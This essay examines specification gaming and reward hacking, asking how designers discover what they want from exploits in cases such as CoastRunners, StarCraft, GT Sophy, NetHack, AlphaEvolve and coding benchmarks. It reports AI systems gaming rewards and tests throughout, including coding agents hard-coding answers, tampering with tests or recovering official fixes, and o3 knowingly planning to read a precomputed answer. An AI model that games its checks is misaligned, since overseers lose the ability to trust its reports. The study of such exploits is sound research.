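# Specification gaming and how designers find out what they want

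## What can an exploit tell a designer?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when an AI system satisfies its objective as written without achieving what the designer intended. A student who copies a classmate's homework does much the same thing, getting the marks without learning the material. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, makes this comparison and reports a collection of around 60 examples from AI research. The behaviour has since spread to systems that people use for work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes coding agents that hard-code the answers to automated tests or tamper with the tests.

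Much of the writing on specification gaming is about how to stop it. A prior question is what the designer can learn from an exploit. The designer may have written the objective badly, or nobody may have pictured the case. Or the designer may never have decided what should happen in such a case, and the system's behaviour raised the question for the first time.

### From a reward function to a behaviour

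Most of the classic examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does. The agent is a program acting in some environment, more or less at random at first. Training strengthens the actions that lead to high totals. Over many rounds the agent acquires a policy, a way of choosing an action in each situation, that collects as much reward over time as the training can find. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from researchers, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. During training, the designer's wishes reach the robot only through those numbers and the setting in which it practises, and the designer looks at what it does at the end.

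A specification is whatever states the task to the system, together with the limits of the environment. It can be a reward function, but also a test suite, a scoring program, a written rule or a rubric (a list of criteria for grading an answer). Intent is what the designer wants from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down or fully settled it. An exploit is a behaviour that games a specification, and a loophole is the gap it uses.

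Designers often cannot reward what they want, either because they can't measure it or because it happens too rarely to learn from. They reward a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for the intended one. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom level and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for success alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which rises as the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

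A related device is reward shaping, in which the designer adds intermediate rewards to help an agent learn faster. Shaping can be harmless. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, who showed that a bonus of the following form never changes which policy is best:

F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

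Here s is the situation before the action a, s′ is the situation after it, φ is any function that scores situations, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Summing the bonuses over n steps, with each discounted for its delay, cancels every intermediate term and leaves γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀). The route between the first and last situations therefore doesn't affect the total. With γ equal to 1, an agent that travels in a circle back to its starting point gets a total bonus of zero. If the designer instead gives a bonus at every checkpoint, the agent can gain by circling.

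### The CoastRunners boat race

The best-known exploit is a boat going round in circles. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, concerns CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The goal "as understood by most humans", they wrote, is to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other players. But players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race when they put the game into an internal benchmark of how well learning systems played racing games.

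The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing after a boat knocked them over. It turned in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

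The circling depended on the layout of the course as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. In those terms, the fault is that a lap of the lagoon earns points even though it brings the boat back to where it began. But by OpenAI's own account, the targets came with the game, and nobody on the team added them to help an agent learn. The game's makers had put them there for people, and the proxy OpenAI borrowed had worked because those players already knew that the point of a race is to finish it.

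### Four readings of an exploit

A designer can interpret an exploit in at least four ways, and each calls for a different response. The names below are working labels, not standard terms.

1. Encoding error: the designer knew what was wanted and wrote it down wrongly. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over.
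2. Unforeseen case: the designer had not thought of the case but judges it at once, and the same way each time. A simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Nobody takes this for walking.
3. Undecided case: the designer had no answer before seeing the case and has to work one out. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a model that wrote code to read an answer key that did not exist. METR chose to count this as reward hacking while doubting that it was really cheating.
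4. Changed aim: the designer had an aim and alters it after seeing what the system did. GT Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained for the racing game Gran Turismo, sometimes drove with two tyres in the grass, which the rules allowed. Peter Wurman of Sony AI told Digital Trends that the team later made changes to keep it between the lines, because the game's developers wanted an example of good racing style.

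One question does most of the sorting. Had the designer been able to look at the case beforehand, would the verdict have been immediate and stable? For an encoding error or an unforeseen case it would have been both. In an undecided case the designer has to stop and think, and may come out somewhere else on another day. A changed aim gives an immediate verdict that the designer later reverses. (The tyres in the grass show how hard this is to establish from outside, since the game's developers may have wanted clean driving all along and only said so once they saw the alternative.)

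A fault is an encoding error, rather than an unforeseen case, if the designer could have caught it by rereading the specification, without seeing any new behaviour. An exploit of such an error shows the designer a bug to fix. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of 154 hard programming problems, contains nine clear examples, in which the test program accepts only one of several valid outputs or contradicts the problem statement. Reward hacking was much more common on these problems than on the rest, and on some of them a model can hardly pass without hard-coding the answers or altering the tests.

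CoastRunners passes the test easily. If the OpenAI team had seen a sketch of the lagoon in advance, they would almost certainly have known that circling it was not what they meant by racing. They assumed as much when they proposed remedies. They suggested that an agent could learn from human demonstrations, because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, and that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. The team had not foreseen the circling, and a poorly chosen proxy allowed it.

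The test is weaker because people usually apply it after the fact. Someone who has just watched a boat burn in a lagoon will find it difficult to believe that they could ever have hesitated over the verdict. A cleaner procedure would fix the verdict first. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this for text games. It plants loopholes, such as a hidden file that contains the solution, and stipulates that reading the file counts as a hack. The twelve models tested took a planted loophole in 17.2 percent of runs on average. Because the verdict is fixed in advance, the benchmark contains no undecided cases. That suits a measurement of models, but it doesn't show how often working designers know their verdicts in advance.

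### How much ramming is acceptable?

Suppose the CoastRunners agent had finished the course in first place by ramming the boats in front of it. OpenAI's post mentions the crashes alongside the fires, as mishaps despite which the agent scored well, but doesn't discuss how much contact is acceptable in a proper win. The stated goal of finishing "preferably" ahead of the other players also leaves open how much a place is worth and what a boat may do to gain one. Few people would object to a nudge in a crowded channel, but most would think an agent that disabled every rival at the start had missed the point. Between those extremes, a designer might hesitate over what to allow, and might decide differently on learning that the agent was a prototype for a harbour ferry.

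In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues at Sony AI (2022) describe training an agent, GT Sophy, to beat top human players in races where human stewards penalise bad driving. The sport tolerates a small amount of unintentional contact. Beyond that, they write, the rules are ambiguous, and the stewards' judgements are subjective and depend on context, such as how the contact affects the cars in the next few moments. The agent received a signal when it touched another car, but no signal about who was to blame.

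Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes what followed. Penalties for every collision made the agent overcautious. When the team made the penalties very large, the agent pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. The team then talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused, but every version left loopholes that let it hit an opponent without penalty. Just over a week before a public event, expert players at the game's developer raced against the latest agents and warned that stewards would throw the agents out for poor sportsmanship.

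Part of the difficulty was writing down a judgment people could already make. Players quickly decided that the bullying agents drove badly, and as far as the account shows, nobody disagreed, but people could not express bad driving as a formula. In the middle range, where the stewards themselves decide case by case, there was no settled answer to encode. Alisa Devlic, who worked on the agent, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026) that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from. When the team chose the size of a penalty, it was also choosing how much aggression to accept.

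H. L. A. Hart described the same problem in law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park, written with cars, buses and motorcycles in mind. Then a child turns up with an electric toy car. Hart says the lawmakers have two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim", and he thinks the first leads to the second. Until the toy car appears, nobody has weighed the child's pleasure against the quiet of the park, so the lawmakers have no aim yet on that point. Ignorance of fact is enough to make a case unforeseen, but the case is undecided only if the aim is also indeterminate.

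Flores (2012) disputes this picture of law in *H.L.A. Hart's "The Concept of Law" and the Moderate Indeterminacy Thesis Reconsidered*, arguing that vague wording need not leave the law without an answer, because interpreters can appeal to more than the words. A designer could similarly argue that the project's purpose already settled the ramming question for anyone who thought it through. Whether such an answer exists before anyone works it out is a separate dispute.

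### Welcome surprises and unwanted loopholes

Some unexpected solutions delight people. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that broke the conventions of expert play and helped it win. David Silver of DeepMind, whose recollections Dharna and colleagues reprint, says Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. Krakovna and colleagues put this move, known as Move 37, at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the flipped Lego block at the other, according to how correct the specification is. Any legal way of winning was welcome because a win was exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted, whereas a high bottom face was only roughly what the Lego researchers wanted.

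The learning algorithm cannot distinguish a brilliant move from a flipped block, because it learns only from actions and the rewards that follow them, and both earn high reward. To tell them apart, it would have to compare the specification with the designer's intent, which is not among its inputs. A better algorithm may, if anything, make the problem worse by finding an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed. Krakovna and colleagues add that people have no objective way to make the distinction either.

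Whether a behavior counts as an exploit also depends on the designer's purpose. According to "Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity", researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms don't need to care whether an agent wins through a loophole, and the loophole is even a good sign. CoastRunners was part of a roughly similar benchmark, but OpenAI wanted to measure racing, so it did not count the boat's circling in the lagoon as a success, even though the boat had optimized its score well.

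METR notes that the boat agent could not have known it was gaming anything, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, but newer language models often can. In one METR task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program, and it planned to retrieve the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed. METR then asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intent, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its exploits to be in line with what users wanted. Designers can use answers like these as an easy but fallible substitute for the test of immediate and stable verdicts. If a model can tell from the task alone that a plan is unwelcome, the intent was probably clear enough before the exploit.

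### The claim to be tested

Definitions of specification gaming tend to take the intent as given. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. But an action can be unintended because it goes against an intention or because no intention covers it, and Move 37 was unintended in the latter sense. The formal version assumes more. As *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) explains, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy "unhackable" relative to a true reward function if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Write J for the expected total reward of a policy. Then for any two policies π and π′:

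if J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π), then J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π)

Suppose policy π finishes the boat race and policy π′ circles the lagoon instead. Switching from π to π′ raises the game's score but lowers the true return, J_true, so the score is a hackable proxy. If π′ instead wins the race by ramming other boats, no one can assign a value to J_true(π′) until someone decides how bad it is to ram a boat.

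If cases of that sort are common, then exploits often show that the designer's intent was never fully formed, and a designer who treats every exploit as a mistake in writing down the objective will misread many of them. This claim about designers could be false, and the lagoon exploit, the most famous in the field, counts against it.

It is hard to tell how often exploits help designers find out what they want. Counting published examples cannot settle the question, because Krakovna's master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, is for behaviours that are "clearly hacks", so it is less likely to include behaviours that left their designers undecided. Better evidence would be records of whether designers immediately rejected the behaviour and corrected the wording, argued about it, or changed their minds.

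## How have designers changed their objectives after an exploit?

A designer who finds an exploit can change the reward so that it no longer favours the behaviour, or change the environment to make the behaviour impossible. Dharna and colleagues sort many of their anecdotes in roughly this way. Sixteen of their 26 accounts are new and come directly from the researchers involved, which makes them some of the better records of what designers concluded when an agent surprised them. Most of these designers knew at once that they did not want the behaviour.

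### Two exploits in StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2019, is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit, and the agents have to coordinate to beat the enemy quickly. To help them learn, the designers rewarded them for the hit points and shield points that enemy units lost. But units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. Samvelyan recalls that the agents stopped finishing these units off and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

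The reward counted damage but not recovery. If an agent strips 10 shield points from a unit, waits for them to regrow and strips them again, it earns another 10 each cycle without getting closer to winning. The shaping formula of Ng and colleagues would have prevented this. If φ(s) is minus the enemy's total hit points and shields, and γ is 1, then ten points of damage adds 10 to the reward, ten points of regrowth subtracts 10, and the cycle earns nothing. Shields regrow under the ordinary rules of StarCraft, so a designer could have caught the fault by checking the reward against those rules. The fault was therefore an encoding error, or very close to one.

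Agents in the same benchmark also found a way to avoid the fighting. Jakob Foerster, who worked on it too, says that the rewards were going up and the team thought the agents were learning to win. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw the units running out of the area where the simulator let the agents control them. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in AI took over, and it was a decent player. The team changed the logic at the boundary to stop the built-in AI from taking over.

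Dharna and colleagues say this escape came after the designers had patched the shield exploit, but Foerster places it in the first experiments, which used no reward shaping. The shield exploit may well have come second, appearing only after the team had added a reward for damage. This case is therefore probably not a good example of one patch provoking the next exploit.

The escape better shows how blurred the line between the two kinds of repair can be. The team could have left the boundary alone and penalised the agents whenever the built-in AI took over. Dharna and colleagues point out that they would then have classified the same behaviour under faulty rewards. The reward and the limits of the environment together specify the task, so a designer can often make the same correction in either place.

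A designer can build a wall against a behaviour knowing only that it is unwanted, but setting a penalty also requires choosing its size. A well-trained agent will still engage in the behaviour whenever it earns more reward than the penalty takes away.

### Hide-and-seek, Pokémon and NetHack

In a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), the designers used both methods over several rounds of repair. Two teams of agents played in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders got a head start and earned reward for staying out of sight, while the seekers earned reward for finding them. In early builds the playground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers.

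The researchers put walls around the playground and added a penalty for going beyond them. The agents then developed tactics the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes and climbing over walls with ramps. Later, the agents found faults in the simulated physics. The seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground. The hiders learned to shove a ramp into a corner of the playground at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of play. The researchers' repair had made this last exploit possible, since the original playground had no outer wall to push a ramp through.

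The blocked doorways were also unplanned, but the researchers were pleased with them. They wanted tactics that a person might try in a real game of hide-and-seek, and surfing on a box and running to infinity both clearly fail that standard. The standard was loose, but it seems to have been enough to sort everything the agents did into wanted and unwanted behavior.

Peter Whidden made a much smaller repair to a Pokémon agent. Pokémon Red is a long role-playing game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before making any progress that the game records. Whidden wanted the agent to explore, so he rewarded novelty. The program stored shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none was within a set distance, it gave the agent a reward and stored the new screen.

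Rewarding new screens got the agent out of the first room quickly. It then stayed in a part of the starting town with moving water, flowers and people walking about, because the animations kept producing screens that the program counted as new. Whidden describes the solution as "an easy fix". He had wanted the agent to travel, which it plainly wasn't doing, so he raised the threshold for how much a screen had to differ to earn a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

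Dharna and colleagues add that the trap depended on three things: a reward for novelty, an animated world and an agent that saw raw pixels. An agent that registered only the presence of flowers, and not their exact shape and colour, would not have fallen into this trap, though it might have found another endless source of novelty in what it did register. So a designer can sometimes remove an exploit by changing what the agent observes, which makes the division between reward and environment even less clear.

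Dharna and colleagues report no fix for the NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels to raise their score. A later team, Klissarov and colleagues (2024), worked on the more specific goal of reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in the same game. They used a language model to judge what looks like progress, turned those judgments into a reward, and used it to help train an agent. The agent reached the Oracle 40 percent of the time, a task at which most earlier methods had failed.

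When the researchers examined the runs, they found that the agent stayed on the first level and never went down to the Oracle. It hunted a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which causes hallucinations in NetHack. A hallucinating player sees every monster change shape at each step. Eventually a monster next to the agent took the shape of the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching the Oracle. Reaching the Oracle is a far more direct goal than scoring points, but the agent still got the reward without doing it. Earlier algorithms had never found this loophole, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored better.

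### Repairs that depended on other people's knowledge

In one nuclear fusion project, physicists recognised the problem rather than the AI team that had trained the agent. The team trained it to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place in a tokamak, a type of reactor, at the Swiss Plasma Center. The agent amazed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds, but it did so partly with coils that served another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalls that the physicists agreed it was a new control strategy and asked the team please not to use it again. The team removed the agent's control of those coils and retrained it.

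No engineer at the centre would have used the coils that way, and nobody had thought to say so. The case was unforeseen only because the physicists had the knowledge and someone else was responsible for the reward function. The designer in the four readings is often several people, and one of them can learn from an exploit what another has known for years.

Designers can also respond to an exploit by changing the information that a judge receives. Pourcel and colleagues (2024) had one language model write programming puzzles and another label the skills each puzzle required, to fill an archive with varied problems. The first model began putting comments at the top of simple programs claiming that they involved difficult skills, and the second model copied the claims into its labels. The researchers kept the goal of variety but showed the labelling model only the code.

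### How large should a collision penalty be?

Sony AI's team had to use penalties rather than an outright ban to limit GT Sophy's contact with other cars, because racing stewards tolerate a little contact. The team's first attempts made the agent either too timid or too rough.

A simple calculation shows what the team was deciding each time it changed a penalty. Suppose that a clean overtake is worth g, a collision costs c, and staying behind earns nothing. If the chance of a collision is p, an attempt to pass earns this much on average:

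(1 − p)g − pc

The agent gains on average by trying to overtake whenever p, the chance of hitting somebody, is below g/(g + c), where g is the reward for overtaking and c is the penalty for a collision. If g is 1, the agent will accept up to a 10 percent chance of hitting somebody when c is 9, and up to 1 percent when c is 99. If the designer makes c large enough, few overtakes are worth attempting.

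*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends a check of this kind for self-driving cars. The designer works out the risk at which the reward function scores two choices equally, and compares it with the risk people find acceptable. For ordinary driving, a designer could at least start with accident rates, whereas the stewards in Gran Turismo had no such figure to offer.

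Gran Turismo therefore fits two of the readings. The bullying was an unforeseen case, since expert players objected to it straight away, but the designers had not decided how much lesser contact to allow.

### From passing tests to mergeable code

Designers of coding benchmarks have revised their objectives several times in two years. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent receives a problem from a real open-source project, and its solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests that came with the original fix. OpenAI published the benchmark because some tasks in its predecessor were impossible. It stopped using SWE-bench Verified a year and a half later because some of the tests were too narrow or too wide, and material from the benchmark had leaked into training (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). According to OpenAI, part of the problem is that developers wrote such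 tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but agents working on it could look up the official fix in the project's version history. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety describe repairing the environment without changing the goal. They moved the history to a hidden folder until grading, gave the agent a fresh history with a single entry, and blocked network access. Such measures can stop the copying without stopping the attempts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model still tried to recover the answer in an environment where it could not leak.

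It is easier to rule out copying the official fix than to say what an honest solution needs beyond passing the tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. Even when the code worked, METR often could not have used it as it was, because it lacked adequate tests, was badly formatted or would have been hard to maintain.

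In a larger study, four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to SWE-bench tasks from three projects, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR (2026) concluded that the maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the contributions that passed the tests. METR does not treat this as a basic limit on the agents' ability, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback. The tests did not measure readability or documentation, so code that neglected them could satisfy the specification as written without the agents looking for loopholes.

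Cognition, which makes coding agents, changed the specification. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that scores a solution by whether a maintainer would merge it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided the criteria into "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on, and less important marks of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

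The task authors also looked for exploits themselves before the benchmark came out. Each one acted as a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to get a passing score with a wrong or unfinished solution. They then wrote a valid but unusual solution to check whether the criteria would unfairly reject it. Designers in the other cases learned about a loophole from the agent, but these authors could find some loopholes in advance and argue about the verdict while it was still easy to change.

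One of the blockers shows how fine these judgments can be. The task was to write a function that prints warnings and to use it for every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and printed the remaining lines directly. The result looks the same on the screen, but if somebody later changes where the function sends its output, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another, so the solution fails the criteria. A maintainer could surely explain that objection, but two careful maintainers might disagree about whether it is serious enough to refuse the whole contribution. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing such criteria is "inherently subjective".

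Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard four months later, with 43 percent more blockers. While sorting the criteria, the team noticed a group it called "thoroughness", which covers things the prompt does not mention but a good programmer would infer. For example, if the prompt points out a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The developers had evidently been applying this standard before anybody named it. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 54.6 percent on the previous version and 45.5 percent on the new one, but the new tasks are also larger, so the stricter criteria can't account for all of the drop.

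In 80 percent of the new tasks, the model solution differs from the code the project had accepted, and Cognition says its reviews often turned up subtle edge cases in the accepted code. Some of the difference may come from how the tasks were rewritten. Still, a maintainer's decision to merge something is evidently an imperfect guide to what the same maintainer will ask for after 40 hours of thought. METR had to adjust its results for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some of that noise may be carelessness, but maintainers also don't reach immediate and stable verdicts on borderline contributions.

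For the benchmark designers, the move to mergeable code is also a change of aim, although the maintainers wanted good code all along. Lu and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks have shown that models can write correct code, and that the interesting question now is whether they write good code.

### How many of the designers were undecided?

| Exploit | What the designers changed | Reading |
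|---|---|---|
| StarCraft agents farm shields | A patch, with no details reported | Encoding error |
| StarCraft agents leave the control area | Environment | Unforeseen case |
| Hiders run away forever | Reward and environment | Unforeseen case |
| Pokémon agent watches flowers | Reward | Unforeseen case |
| NetHack agents camp on early levels | No change reported | Unforeseen case |
| NetHack agent hallucinates the Oracle | No change reported | Unforeseen case |
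| Fusion agent strains the reactor | Available actions | Unforeseen case for the AI team |
| Puzzle writer mislabels its code | What the labelling model reads | Unforeseen case |
| GT Sophy hits other cars | Reward, several times | Unforeseen case for bullying, undecided for lesser contact |
| Code passes tests but is not mergeable | Grading criteria | Changed aim for the benchmark, undecided at the borderline |

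In two of the ten cases, the designers had left part of what they wanted undecided. They were trying to write down a standard that people apply case by case, and they had to say how much of something was too much. In the other eight, the designers could reject the behaviour outright.

Two in ten is not an estimate of how often this happens, because people are less likely to retell a case in which designers spent a month disagreeing about the weight of a penalty. Designers also have it unusually easy with games, since somebody has already decided what counts as winning.

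### Trial and error in published work

A survey of ordinary research papers avoids some of this selection. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and wrote to authors to ask how they had chosen their reward functions. Authors described the process for eight of the papers, and all had used trial and error. They trained the agent, looked at how it drove, adjusted the reward and trained it again. Designers in this field therefore normally revise an objective after seeing the results, whether or not anyone calls the result an exploit.

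The rewards that came out of this process often contained advice on how to drive. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and that two more arguably did. Designers rewarded their agents for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Such advice is bad in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

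Knox and colleagues treat trial and error as a warning sign, because adjusting the reward to improve an agent's performance can have effects that nobody examines. One danger is that the reward comes to suit a particular learning algorithm. In the case of the hallucinating NetHack agent, for example, the check for reaching the Oracle looked sound until an algorithm explored well enough to find the mold.

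Trial and error also leaves little record of what the designer thought beforehand. Someone who raises a collision penalty until the car drives acceptably may have known from the start what acceptable driving was, or may have worked it out while watching, and the final penalty is the same either way. Knox and colleagues propose a check that could help distinguish the two cases. Where people agree that one drive is better than another, the reward function should rank them in the same order. If the designer collects those rankings first and the reward function later fails the check, the fault is in the reward function. But the people with interests in driving include passengers, manufacturers, regulators and cyclists, and the weight each interest deserves varies with the place and the vehicle, so people will not agree on how to rank some pairs of drives.

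They advise designers to use an agent's behaviour only to improve how the reward measures outcomes, or to tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the true one. Whidden could easily have followed this advice because he could tell whether the agent had travelled. It would have been harder for the Sony AI team, which had no agreed measure of a sporting race to improve.

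## Do people know what they want before they see results?

Designers who tune a reward function by trial and error rarely write down what they want before each run. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have gathered some of this missing evidence by watching people set objectives for AI systems and asking them to explain their choices. Many of these people revised an objective after seeing results. Their revisions don't show that they had all started out undecided, because people also revise an objective when they know what they want but struggle to put it into words or code.

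### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that tackles mathematical problems by writing programs. The user gives it a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program (usually a naive attempt at a solution), and an evaluation function, which is a program that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes to the starting program, the evaluation function scores the new versions, and the search continues from the promising ones. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function.

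*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Gergely Bérczi, 2026) gives a simple example in which each program proposes the centres of some circles. The evaluation function rejects malformed answers, computes the radius r from the centres and returns r as the score. AlphaEvolve keeps rewriting the program to make r larger, and the program may use any method.

Bérczi's paper came out of a study that Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) report in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. They gave 11 mathematicians at US and European universities access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians worked on research problems they chose themselves and created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks of active use, read their messages in a shared channel and logged every experiment. Two researchers separately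 labelled recurring patterns in the interviews and messages, then compared labels and resolved their differences.

They call the main pattern "intentmaking", in which users discover, frame and refine a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. They argue that users of an ordinary coding assistant mostly know what they want and have to communicate it, while users doing open-ended research have to experiment to find their goal. The idea owes something to Donald Schön, who described professionals working out what a problem is while they solve it.

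Some of their examples fit a more modest description. In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat planes generalised to any number of dimensions) as possible. AlphaEvolve's search was failing because the score changed only when a program used one fewer hyperplane, so it didn't measure progress towards that point. The mathematician considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team then suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search try incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

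The mathematician knew throughout that a solution had to slice every edge. The two of them were working out a shaping reward. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report a similar experience with a problem about touching cylinders. Their goal was the same whichever score they used. They could have counted the cylinders that touched, but AlphaEvolve did better and worked faster with a score that varied smoothly with the distances between cylinders.

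### A list with a false length

AlphaEvolve also produced real exploits. One participant reported that it had created a new kind of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, the language AlphaEvolve uses, a program can define its own type of list and set the number returned when other code checks the list's length. If a score depends on length, the program can in effect set its own score. This exploit was unforeseen, and few people would think to guard against it, but any mathematician who saw it would know it wasn't progress.

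Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. Some conditions, such as a function being positive everywhere, are hard for a program to check fully, so the evaluation function checks a discrete version, for instance by testing separate points. A function can be positive at every tested point and still be negative in between. The mathematicians could have found this fault by rereading the evaluation function, so it is an encoding error.

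The AlphaEvolve interface includes an AI critic that looks for known exploits before a run starts. Bäuerle and colleagues say it caught many common ones, but others still emerged during the search. One participant said AlphaEvolve had often been cheating when it seemed to be doing well.

The participants adapted by running short trials before long ones. They first tested the code and looked at pictures of the results, then launched an exploratory run, watched the score, stopped the run and started a modified version. The researchers chart one participant's runs on a problem about matrix connectivity, and they consider this participant representative. The participant's early experiments were short, and the multi-day runs came only after several rounds of changes.

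Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish domain experimentation, through which the mathematicians learned about their problems, from instrument experimentation, through which they learned about AlphaEvolve. They compare the latter to a laboratory scientist calibrating equipment. Learning about a problem can change what a mathematician wants to find, while learning about AlphaEvolve mostly changes how they ask for it. The exploits, the trial runs and the hyperplane exchange all seem to be instrument experimentation. The researchers note that users often knew what answer they were looking for. One user could see the score approaching the interesting region but doubted that it would get there.

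Still, a mathematician with a clear goal may not have an opinion beforehand on every choice that goes into a score. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another paper from the study, Bérczi points out that the meaning of a result depends on the test cases, the penalties, the tie-breakers and the rule for when to stop. Probably nobody has a settled view on a tie-breaker before having to pick one.

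Some participants also wanted things the score did not measure. They let experiments continue after finding a good solution in case a simpler one turned up, because they hoped to find an idea they could use elsewhere. They seem to have known from the start that they wanted this, but it was hard to score.

The number of revisions is a poor measure of how undecided people were. One participant deliberately spent little time thinking about what they wanted because they expected it to be easier to correct the system's guess. If a first draft takes almost no effort to get, even someone with a clear goal may not bother to describe that goal carefully.

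The study also had only eleven participants, and its findings rest on the researchers' reading of interviews and messages. The researchers do not report how many experiments participants restarted because of an exploit, a technical fault or a change of goal. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, at least three had helped build AlphaEvolve, and they were studying an interface their team had designed. The participants had help from that team and no strict limit on computing costs, so they could start over more often than most researchers can.

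### Criteria drift

The best-known evidence that people are undecided about what they want before they see results comes from grading the output of language models. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool for developers who want to check thousands of outputs automatically. A developer writes criteria in plain language or accepts suggestions from a language model. The model then drafts several checks for each criterion, some of them short programs and others grading instructions for a second model. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best with those marks.

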